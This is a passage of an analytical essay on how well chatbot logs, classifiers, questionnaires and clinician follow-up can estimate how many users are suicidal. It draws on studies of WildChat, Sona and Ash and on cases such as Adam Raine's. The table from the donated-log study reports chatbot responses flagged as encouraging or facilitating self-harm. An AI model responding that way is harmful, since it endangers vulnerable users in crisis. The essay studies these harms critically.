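OpenAI also published figures on how well its chatbot replies, which don't measure the accuracy of the estimate. The post reports that an updated model complied with the company's desired behavior in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement from the same day, gives that model a score of 0.933 on a test involving self-harm intent, up from 0.874 for the previous version. Even if the chatbot replied well to every suicidal user, the separate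 system for counting them could miss half or wrongly include thousands of people writing fiction.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a person the user has chosen in advance. When the automated system flags talk of self-harm that may indicate a serious safety concern, trained staff review the situation before anyone receives an alert. The share of flags that these reviewers uphold would be a direct estimate of positive predictive value, though only for adults who had signed up for the feature and under a stricter standard than the one behind the 0.15%. It would still be more than the public has now, but OpenAI has published neither that share nor the number of alerts.

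### WildChat, a collection that anyone can read

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's count, so some use public collections of chatbot conversations released for research. The best known is WildChat. Its creators put two free chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models and datasets. According to *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, visitors didn't need an account, but they first saw an agreement about how the project would collect, use and share their data. The first million conversations date from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

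The project stored each conversation with the visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and some browser details. Before release, it used software to remove names and other identifying details. *WildFeedback* (2024), which used the collection to study user satisfaction, explains that the project also worked out each visitor's country and state, then replaced the IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address.

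Hashes don't reliably identify individuals, because everyone in a student residence might share one address, while a single phone can have several in a day. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, used the hashes to link conversations in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, but treats its results about individual users with caution. After cleaning, the dataset had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Most conversations in the first release consisted of a single message and reply. Researchers therefore can't use WildChat to calculate an equivalent of OpenAI's weekly share of users, and they could rarely use it to follow someone through a crisis.

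The visitors weren't typical ChatGPT users either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with WildChat's chatbots, suggests they were probably more technically minded, since they had found Hugging Face. The chatbots were free and required no login, so they may also have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people trying to get explicit or prohibited content. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which examined what people reveal about themselves to chatbots, also warns that the set-up might encourage more sensitive or disallowed requests.

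People might disclose suicidal thoughts more frankly when no account or payment card carries their name. But the project also told users that it would share their conversations, which would give a person in crisis good reason to close the page. Researchers can't tell from the collection itself which effect is stronger.

The later data also include a lot of activity that isn't conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations and addresses, and limited its main analysis to the period before September 2024 to avoid most of them. One cleaning step removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. A few such addresses could change any percentage calculated over all conversations.

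### How much of WildChat concerns mental health

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for mental-health content in 620,699 conversations from WildChat-4.8M. The model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how clearly the user was seeking help, how much clinical language appeared, and how severe the distress was.

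The researchers then counted conversations under two definitions. The conservative definition required an identifiable real person as the participant and an explicit request for help with a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The expansive definition included any conversation in which mental health was at least a minor topic, which gave 30,394 (4.90%). The second count is 23 times the first, though both used the same conversations and classifier.

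The study reports no separate percentage for suicide. Its 0.21% is the share of conversations in which people asked for help with any psychological problem, whereas OpenAI's similar figure, 0.15%, is the share of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent. McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies count crisis conversations separately from broader emotional ones. Their conservative definition would also suit a suicide count poorly, because it requires a request for help and would exclude someone who types that they don't want to be alive but asks for nothing.

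According to the abstract, the study evaluates how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots. But WildChat's creators didn't collect ages, and the researchers describe no attempt to identify younger users, so the results aren't specific to adolescents.

### Correcting a count for classifier errors

To test the classifier, two members of the research team read 370 conversations and marked each as related to mental health or not. A third member decided the 22 on which they disagreed. Measured against these labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 67%.

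When researchers know the sensitivity and specificity of a test, they can correct the share that it flags. Flagged conversations consist of true cases that the classifier caught and non-cases that it flagged by mistake. The flagged share is therefore the true prevalence times sensitivity, plus the remaining share times one minus specificity. Rearranging this gives the standard correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

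For the expansive count, the numerator is 0.049 + 0.95 − 1 = −0.001 and the denominator is 0.87 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.82, so the corrected prevalence is about −0.1%. This impossible negative share arises because a classifier with 95% specificity would flag 5% of conversations even if none of them had anything to do with mental health, and this one flagged only 4.90%. In principle, false positives alone could account for all the flagged conversations.

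That is unlikely to be literally true, since the reviewers did find conversations about mental health. The specificity is also uncertain because it comes from only roughly 330 conversations that the reviewers judged unrelated to mental health. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 92% to 97%, and at 97% the corrected prevalence would be about 2%. The paper's margin of error for the expansive count is only 4.84% to 4.95% because it accounts for chance in which conversations were included but not for the classifier's mistakes.

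The classifier seems to have flagged a much larger share of the validation sample than of the full dataset. The paper doesn't give the validation counts, but one set that reproduces its accuracy figures is 34 true cases flagged, 5 missed, 17 non-cases flagged and 314 correctly left unflagged. On those counts, the classifier flagged 51 of the 370 conversations, or about 14%. In the full dataset it flagged 4.90% even under the expansive definition, which would be about 18 of 370. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

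The article does not explain the difference and describes the sample only as "randomly selected". The researchers may have added extra mental-health conversations to have enough to test, or they may have counted conversations as flagged under a looser rule than the one they used later.

The correction depends on the answer. If the sample contained extra conversations on or near the topic, its non-cases were probably harder to classify than ordinary requests for code or recipes. Specificity across the whole dataset would then be higher than 95%, and the true share could be much closer to 4.90%. The positive predictive value wouldn't apply to the whole dataset either. If 2% of all conversations truly concerned mental health, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 26% of flagged conversations would be true cases.

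The conservative count of 0.21% has no accuracy figures of its own. The reviewers marked whether a conversation was related to mental health, which is a much broader question than whether a real person was asking for help. At 0.21%, a truly random sample of 370 conversations would contain about one that met the conservative definition, too few to measure sensitivity.

The same correction shows that OpenAI's estimate could depend heavily on small differences in specificity. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether 0.15% is the raw share of users that the system flagged or an estimate already adjusted for errors. If it is the raw share, and sensitivity is 80%, a specificity of 99.99% gives a true rate of about 0.18%, or 1.4 million people a week. With a specificity of 99.9%, the true rate is about 0.06%, or half a million people, and at 99.85% it is zero.

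Showing that specificity is that high takes a lot of reading. If reviewers check 370 non-cases and find no mistakes, they can be reasonably confident only that specificity is above about 99%. To show with the same confidence that it is above 99.99%, they would need around 30,000 non-cases without a mistake. Reviewing a sample of the flagged users would take less work. If clinicians looked at 1,000 of them and judged 550 to be expressing planning or intent, the positive predictive value would be 55%. Multiplying the flagged share by that value, then dividing by sensitivity, gives the same corrected rate. Sensitivity would still be hard to estimate, because the missed cases are scattered among hundreds of millions of users who were never flagged.

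### Stories, role-play, tests and worried friends

These calculations treat false positives as random, but many have recognizable causes and don't average out as more data is collected. Fiction is the most obvious cause. A request for a chapter about a suicidal character can contain every word that a classifier is built to detect, and a writer may return to that character for weeks.

When Anthropic tested its definitions of emotional conversations on WildChat, a large share of the first sample consisted of requests to create content, such as advertisements for coaching businesses, sample assessment reports and stories, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). The researchers used Claude to identify and exclude these requests. In a check of about 100 conversations, Claude's decisions matched those of human reviewers 93.9%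 of the time. A filter like this could remove much of the fiction from conversations that a suicide classifier had already flagged, though Anthropic tested it on conversations in general, not on ones about suicide.

Role-play is harder to filter out. Anthropic instructed Claude to treat ordinary stories as content creation, but not to do the same with interactive sexual role-play, which the researchers wanted to study separately. In role-play the user speaks as a character, often in the first person and for many messages, so a line about wanting to die may look exactly like a disclosure. The only sign that it isn't one might be the message that set up the scene, which a program that reads messages one at a time would miss.

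Removing all fiction would create the opposite error, because some people express their own thoughts through a character when stating them directly is harder. Anthropic's December 2025 post lists fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress among the cases where a user's intent is unclear. Even a human reader with the full text may have to guess in those cases, so the labels used to grade the classifier may also be guesses.

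A company's everyday classifier may flag fiction on purpose. According to Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, its systems look for users who may be having thoughts of suicide or self-harm, fiction with significant themes of suicide, and people seeking advice about someone else in distress. Users in all three cases see a banner with crisis services. This is sensible, since showing the banner to a novelist does little harm, while failing to show it to a person in danger could do a great deal. But it means that the number of banners displayed would be a poor measure of how many users are suicidal, even if the classifier worked exactly as intended.

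Testers create false cases too. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, staff tried more than 4,000 prompts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. In a log, those accounts would look like teenagers in crisis. A dozen accounts make no difference among 900 million users, but they could distort a small count, such as the number of teenagers in one region who wrote about suicide in a given week. Testing could distort counts more in WildChat, where many visitors may have come to see what the chatbots would do.

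Finally, some people write about someone else who is at risk. If a father describes his daughter's suicide plan and asks what to say to her, the conversation contains explicit signs of suicidal planning and a real person is in danger, but the system would flag the father's account. A count of users would record him as suicidal, and if his daughter had also told the chatbot about her plan, it would count one crisis as two people.

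## Conversations checked against questionnaires and clinicians

Counts like OpenAI's cover only what people type to a chatbot. Researchers need a second measure, such as a questionnaire or a call from a clinician, to find out whether what people type matches their risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from August 2026, calls research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent". The most direct evidence comes from studies of two mental-health chatbots, Sona and Ash, and people with ties to the chatbots' makers took part in both.

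### Two kinds of alert on Sona

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested a system in which Sona's software raises an alert and a clinician then tries to reach the person (*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*). Glasner is chief scientific officer of Pelago, which developed Sona, supervises it and offers it to employers and health plans (*Building safety into mental health AI*).

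The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and CloudResearch, websites where people sign up to take part in studies, so the participants hadn't come to Sona looking for help. All of them lived in the United States, and they had to have a job or health insurance to take part. The first phase, in April 2026, was open to adults whatever their symptoms. The second, in July, took only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because the researchers wanted enough suicidal disclosures to study.

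In both phases, participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, inside the app. Item 9 asks how often in the past two weeks the person has been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer above "not at all" sent an alert to the clinicians. In phase 1, 81 of 624 people (13%) gave such an answer. In phase 2, 133 of 650 (20.5%) did, but they were selected for their symptoms, so this figure can't show how common these thoughts are among chatbot users in general.

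In Phase 2, a language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) also read the transcript after each conversation ended and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal ideation, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. Sona had instructions to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and social withdrawal, appeared together. Suicidal thoughts were therefore more likely to come up with Sona than with a general-purpose chatbot, which might never ask.

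Over 30 days, item 9 produced 234 alerts and the conversations produced 50. Altogether, 172 people triggered at least one.

### How far the alerts overlapped

Glasner and colleagues don't report how many people triggered both kinds of alert, which is the most useful number for judging what logs can add. Of the 172 people who triggered a questionnaire alert by endorsing item 9 at any point, at least 122 (71%) never triggered a conversation alert that month, because the 50 conversation alerts came from at most 50 people.

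Of the 172 people, 39 had not endorsed item 9 at the start. Some of them may have done so later, so the number who came to the clinicians' attention through conversation alone could be anywhere from zero to 39. Anyone identified only that way would be the strongest argument for reading logs.

The classifier may have missed what the 122 wrote, or they may never have written about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians read the available conversations of people who had triggered either kind of alert and found no further cases of ongoing active suicidal ideation that needed an alert. It seems that most of the 122 had not told Sona about active thoughts of suicide. They may still have mentioned a passive wish to be dead, which item 9 covers but the clinicians were not looking for.

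The classifier also did very well on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations from outside the study that four clinical experts had labeled. Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) built a related collection in *CRADLE Bench* to test whether language models can recognize suicidal ideation, domestic violence and other crises. In CRADLE-Dialogue, the classifier flagged all 58 dialogues with ongoing active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged only two of 309 others. Those 309 were relatively easy to rule out because the test excluded dialogues with weaker warning signs.

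The same classifier therefore has a sensitivity of 100% against the experts' labels and at most 29% against item 9. The experts labeled suicidal thoughts that appeared in the dialogues, whereas item 9 also identifies people who may have talked to Sona only about other things, such as work, during the month.

### What clinicians found when they called

Clinicians responded quickly in phase 2, first trying to make contact after an average of 11.5 minutes for the 91 alerts with a known response time. But they reached only 73 of the 172 people. In phase 1, when they relied on phone calls and email, they reached 25 of 81. Adding text messages probably helped, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2 were by text.

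Those who agreed to an assessment answered the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and any past suicide attempt. A "yes" to any of them makes the result positive. The clinician then asks whether the person is having thoughts of killing themselves right now, and a "yes" to that makes the result acute.

In phase 2, 53 people completed 71 assessments. Thirty were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was acute. Fifty of the assessments followed questionnaire alerts and 21 followed conversation alerts. The paper doesn't split the results by type of alert, so readers can't tell which type was more likely to be right.

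The 40 positive results are hard to interpret because a suicide attempt from decades ago is enough to produce one. In phase 1, seven of the 22 people assessed were positive, and two of those seven denied current suicidal thoughts but reported a past attempt. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for phase 2. One interviewee said they had not been in crisis and had only been talking about their history, though they had found the clinician's contact heartwarming.

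The 30 negative results are not necessarily false alarms either. Item 9 covers two weeks, and a person's thoughts can pass in that time. Of the 83 people who endorsed it at the start of phase 2 and answered again after 30 days, 45 no longer did. Some people may also have preferred not to tell a stranger on the phone about their thoughts.

The acute case shows that a person's answer can depend on who asks. This participant endorsed item 9 at the start of the study, but the clinicians could not reach them by phone, email or text. A month later the participant endorsed it again, replied by text, and told a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. When police arrived, the participant denied any suicidal intent. Both alerts came from the questionnaire, and the published account mentions no conversation alert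 for this participant.

Conversation logs might provide some information about the 99 people whom clinicians never reached. After their first alert, 55 of them had 546 more conversations with Sona. Glasner and colleagues report this as a measure of continued use and warn that it doesn't establish that anyone was safe. When clinicians reviewed conversations for missed suicidal ideation, they included the available ones from people they had never reached, and they found no active ideation that needed a further alert. For many of these people, the conversations may be the only detailed record of the weeks after the alert.

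### What item 9 gets wrong

Doctors have used item 9 for years, so its errors are better documented than those of any chatbot classifier. It flags far more people than longer assessments do. *Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk* (2015) compared three measures in 1,416 patients at a psychiatric outpatient clinic. Item 9 was positive for 24% of them, and the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a more detailed set of questions, was positive for 6%. In their own assessments in the medical records, clinicians had noted suicidal risk in only 1.4%.

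The 1.4% is probably too low, since some patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians and a clinician may record only what seems serious. Even so, most people who endorsed item 9 were negative on the Columbia scale, which they also completed themselves on a computer.

The item also misses people. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* (Chung, Hanley and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders, item 9 identified 75% of those who were positive on the longer Columbia scale. Its positive predictive value was 27.5%, so nearly three in four people who endorsed it were negative on the Columbia scale.

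Some of the disagreement arises because the tools cover different periods. Anyone who has ever attempted suicide screens positive on the ASQ, the tool Sona's clinicians used, while item 9 covers only the past two weeks. *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*, a study of young people with diabetes, compared the two. Item 9 identified only 19 of the 34 participants who screened positive on the ASQ. When the researchers dropped the ASQ's question about past attempts, item 9's sensitivity among participants with type 1 diabetes rose from 60% to 92%.

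Chat logs undercount suicidal thoughts because some people never mention them to the chatbot, while Item 9 mostly overcounts because it also flags many people whom a fuller assessment would not. Both errors contribute to the gap between the two measures in the Sona study, and the positive predictive value from Chung and colleagues gives a very rough idea of how much each contributes. If it applied to the 122 people who triggered only the questionnaire alert, about 34 would also have been positive on the Columbia scale and 88 would not. The real split could be quite different, because the patients in Chung's study all had mood disorders, and the people who didn't mention suicidal thoughts to Sona may have been less ill, or more guarded, than those who did.

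### Clinicians reading Ash conversations

*Beyond Simulations*, from January 2026, audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Half were from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six researchers were employees of the company, and a fifth received research funding from it. The users had chosen to use Ash and had agreed to share their data for research. This makes their conversations more realistic than those of Sona's recruits, though people who agree to share may be more trusting, or less distressed, than those who refuse.

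Ash has two ways of responding to risk. The chatbot can offer crisis resources in its reply, and a separate safety classifier can put a banner on the screen. To check both, the researchers had another language model, the "judge", check every conversation four times for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the safety classifier had missed.

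In December the judge flagged 224 conversations, and the safety classifier had also flagged 156 of them. Psychologists read the other 68 and confirmed suicidal or self-injury content in 35. The classifier therefore caught at most 82% of the genuine cases that the judge found (156 of 191, if all 156 were genuine). Over both months, psychologists confirmed such content in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three concerned non-suicidal self-injury.

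The audit also shows how easily a change in threshold can create an apparent trend. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags. The number of flagged conversations fell from 576 to 224. A health official who saw only those two numbers might have concluded that suicidal conversations had dropped by 61% in three months.

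Psychologists had read only flagged conversations, so they could not find any that both programs had missed. To address this, the researchers later drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without knowing what the programs had flagged. The clinicians found six with suicidal or self-injury content. The judge, using the December threshold, had flagged 11, including all six. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 55%. Nearly half the flags were wrong because such conversations are rare.

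The 100% sensitivity is based on only six cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. If the judge caught only 54% of such conversations, it would still have about a 2.5% chance (0.54 multiplied by itself six times) of catching all six. That is roughly the usual statistical cutoff for ruling out luck, so any sensitivity above 54% remains possible. To raise the bottom of the interval to 95%, the judge would have to catch about 72 cases out of 72. At six cases per 600 conversations, clinicians would need to read around 7,200 conversations to find that many.

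Ash had offered crisis resources in all six cases. From this the researchers calculate that probably fewer than 0.5% of all conversations involved someone at risk who got no such resources. But only about 1% of the conversations had suicidal or self-injury content, and 0.5% is half of that, so the sample can't rule out that Ash fails to offer resources to a substantial share of the people at risk.

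One Ash user wrote in an invented code, without explicitly mentioning self-harm or suicide. Ash recognized the code and offered crisis resources. A key-phrase search like those researchers have used on crisis-line chats would probably have found nothing. But the audit would count a conversation as a correct negative if Ash, the judge and the clinicians all missed the user's code, so it could only find codes that at least one of them understood.

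Two psychologists gave the same answer on 332 of the 343 flagged conversations they reviewed. But the audit had no questionnaire or phone call to compare with the conversations, so it tests whether the programs detect what users say and can't show how many users had suicidal thoughts but didn't mention them.

### People who say nothing to the chatbot

Participants in the Sona study had reasons to keep quiet. They had signed up for a research study and perhaps had no wish to confide in a chatbot. Before the screening, the app also told them that a member of the clinical team would contact them if they reported anything that raised safety concerns. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that this message may have led some people to underreport.

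A study that didn't use a chatbot suggests how large that effect can be. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, used phones to survey people with recent suicidal thoughts three times a day for 30 days. If someone rated active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to call them within 12 hours. Afterwards, 81 people remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, and 48 of them (59%) said they had hidden those thoughts or rated them lower than they were. Among those who had considered doing so, the most common reason was that they didn't want the researchers to contact them.

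Most of this concealment was partial. Of the 94 people who completed the follow-up survey, 92 had reported at least some suicidal thoughts during the month, but they had generally understated them on particular days. If chatbot users behave similarly, logs could be better at identifying who has suicidal thoughts than at showing when those thoughts are worst. That would weaken one of the main arguments for logs, which is that they record a crisis day by day.

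The warning may have had less effect on Sona's users. Several of the seven people interviewed were surprised to hear from a clinician, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. One had expected an automated message at most. But the researchers interviewed only people who had triggered an alert, so they missed anyone the warning had silenced completely.

Users of general-purpose chatbots may be more open because they expect no such call, or they may never think to mention suicide. The share of suicidal users who don't mention it could therefore be higher or lower than in the Sona study. No one has yet given a large sample of ordinary chatbot users a questionnaire and compared their answers with their logs.

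Even the Sona study followed up only people who had triggered an alert. The other 478 participants in phase 2 answered "not at all" to item 9 whenever they completed it and said nothing to Sona that raised an alert. If some of them hid suicidal thoughts in both the questionnaire and the conversations, the two results would have matched but both been wrong. Calling a random sample of the 478 might have revealed a few such people, if they were willing to tell a clinician what they had kept from the app.

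## Transcripts of people who died or were harmed

The Sona and Ash studies looked for suicidal thoughts, and most people who have such thoughts never attempt suicide. To learn what people write before a suicide, researchers have to start from a death and work backwards. They already do this in psychological autopsies, where they interview the relatives, friends and sometimes the doctors of someone who has died, collect medical and other records, and piece together the person's last months. A group in Los Angeles that included the psychologist Edwin Shneidman developed the method in the late 1950s, when the county coroner wanted help deciding whether certain deaths were suicides or accidents.

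The method depends on what other people noticed and still remember. Relatives can't report thoughts that the person hid from them, and they usually give their account months after the death, after going over the same weeks many times looking for a reason. A dated transcript comes from before the death, so memory hasn't changed it, and it may include things that no relative knew. But it leaves out most of what relatives can describe, such as whether the person had stopped eating or seeing friends, so it works better alongside the interviews than in place of them.

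### Sophie Rottenberg

In one recent case, interviews alone would have missed that a woman had confided her distress only to ChatGPT. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, quit her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington, D.C., in 2024 and spent the summer traveling. That fall she complained of poor sleep and anxiety, which her parents put down to her job search. Around Thanksgiving she used the word "depression" for the first time. She died by suicide in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents and best friend hadn't known how bad things were, and that her therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

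Months later the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had been using it as a therapist named Harry, and had told it about the suicidal thoughts she kept from the people around her. A psychological autopsy without the log would have described a driven young woman with insomnia, worries about work and, towards the end, depression. Her human therapist would have said she hadn't seemed suicidal.

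ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Reiley may well be right, since someone who gets some relief from confiding in a chatbot has less reason to tell anyone else. But people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and the log can't show whom Rottenberg would have told without a chatbot. A researcher with the full text could at least look for moments when she considered telling someone and check whether ChatGPT encouraged her to.

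### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's own flags

Reiley and her husband decided not to sue. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Their lawsuit made public how often the company's own system flagged one user over several months, information that outside researchers rarely see.

OpenAI's system classed 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the complaint. It gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50%, and 23 a score above 90%, according to Tech Policy Press. Daily Citizen, a news site run by the Christian organization Focus on the Family, reports from the complaint that such messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

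If the plaintiffs' figures are right, OpenAI's software can give every message a dated risk score, which is close to what a researcher would want for studying the course of a crisis. As in the Ash audit, the results would depend heavily on the threshold, since only 23 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 90%.

The roughly eightfold rise in weekly flags is harder to interpret, because the news reports don't give the total number of messages he sent each week. A New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database says he also talked to ChatGPT about politics, philosophy, girls and family. If he was writing eight times as much on every subject by April, the system would have flagged the same share of his messages as before. It would also help to know how many other users had an equally steep rise in flags but did not die, which only OpenAI could count.

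OpenAI initially said that it was saddened by the death and that ChatGPT has safeguards, such as directing people to crisis helplines. It added that these work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide*, 2025). In October the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before the death. Their lawyers said this changed the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct (TIME, 2025). In its answer to the complaint that November, OpenAI denied causing the death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In February 2026 OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on all such cases, saying that initial filings often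 leave out many of the circumstances.

That same month a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) calls all 12 wrongful-death cases. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion behind the order discussed eight cases and described only five as wrongful-death cases.

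By December 2026, 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. The stricter standards of product liability law would not apply to a service. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

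### Nineteen donated logs

Lawsuits make only excerpts public, but a team led from Stanford University obtained longer logs by asking for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study provides little evidence about suicidal users without delusions.

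Five members of the team began by reading samples of the logs and listing behaviors that seemed harmful or common. They narrowed the list from 53 to 28 codes, each with a written definition and examples. The codes included the user expressing suicidal thoughts and the chatbot claiming to be conscious. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. For codes about harm, they accepted only scores of 9 or 10, which reduces false positives but misses more true cases.

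Gemini flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69. The code covers only explicit statements about the present or future and includes serious self-harm without an intent to die, so the 69 are not all suicidal ideation. They make up about 0.02% of all messages, less than the 0.05% OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT as a whole, even though every log in the study came from someone who had reportedly been harmed and one of the 19 people died by suicide. OpenAI also counted implicit signs, which probably explains part of the gap, but such a small percentage clearly doesn't mean that a group of users is safe.

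Moore and colleagues then checked how the chatbot responded within the next three messages, which would usually include two of its replies. Their percentages include a small statistical adjustment, but readers can still work out the approximate counts. The last column comes from a separate check, in which human raters judged ten messages that Gemini had flagged for each code.

| Chatbot's response | Published share | Approximate count, of 69 | Flags judged correct, of 10 |
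| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged the user's painful feelings | 66.2% | 47 | 5 |
| Discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help | 56.4% | 40 | 7 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 | 3 |

The 9.9% figure is the most alarming and the least certain. If only three in ten of those flags are correct, about two of the seven flagged responses encouraged self-harm. One message that Gemini flagged in the check was about resurrecting other beings and did not clearly concern harm to the user. But the check covered only ten messages, and a flag right after a suicidal disclosure is probably more likely to be correct than one elsewhere in the logs. The percentages also describe very few people, because only three of the 19 users had five or more confirmed messages.

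The chatbots' messages suggest that the search for suicidal thoughts missed a lot. Gemini flagged 475 chatbot messages as discouraging self-harm, and ten of the 19 users had received at least five of these. Some flags will be wrong, and a chatbot may have repeated itself or reacted to something harmless. But chatbots may also have been responding to hints, or to remarks about past suicidal thoughts, which the code for users' messages excluded. Researchers looking for indirect disclosures in logs could start with the messages just before a chatbot offers help.

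Donated logs are also less complete than they look. Eight of the 19 were PDF or Word files without usable message times, so the researchers couldn't tell how far apart messages were sent. Five users supplied only one conversation each. ChatGPT's export keeps the original when a user edits and resends a message, but the researchers had to follow one version of each conversation, so their analysis could have missed a suicidal remark that a user later replaced.

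### 185 accounts of harm

Written accounts are easier to collect than logs. In September 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues) analyzed 185 reports that people submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website. Ninety-five came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of clinically experienced raters coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters found delusions in 102 of the reports.

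Suicidal ideation appeared in 11 reports, suicide attempts in three, self-harm in four and deaths by suicide in four. All four deaths were reported second-hand. The raters agreed completely on the deaths and fairly well on ideation (a kappa of 0.77), but they had only what people wrote on a form, with no conversations or medical records to check it against.

The count of 11 is probably too low. The form for relatives listed "Deaths" among the harms but had no option for suicidal thoughts, so these appeared only if the writer brought them up. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome may have happened even if a report doesn't mention it.

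The reports also overrepresent the worst outcomes. In the US figures for 2024, about 290 people reported serious thoughts of suicide for each death, while these reports include fewer than three of ideation per death. A bereaved parent has much more reason to file a report than someone whose suicidal thoughts passed after a week. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as an early warning signal that doesn't show how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them. The study doesn't independently confirm the 19-log study, because the Human Line Project supplied participants to both and some people may be in each.

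The reports also differ depending on who wrote them. Social isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand reports but only 31% of first-hand ones. Relatives may notice isolation that the person doesn't, or they may write in mainly about the most severe cases. Psychological autopsies have the same problem, and they include only the relatives' accounts.

### What cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Rottenberg's log and her family's account show that a person can discuss suicide with a chatbot for months without her therapist knowing. Researchers can also draw hypotheses from such cases, such as whether a steep rise in weekly flags often comes before an attempt, or whether people who confide in a chatbot stop confiding in friends.

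These transcripts can't show how often such cases occur. At the WHO's worldwide suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The true number could be different, because the users differ from the world's population in age, income and country. But it would certainly be far larger than the few dozen cases in the news and the courts, which aren't a random sample.

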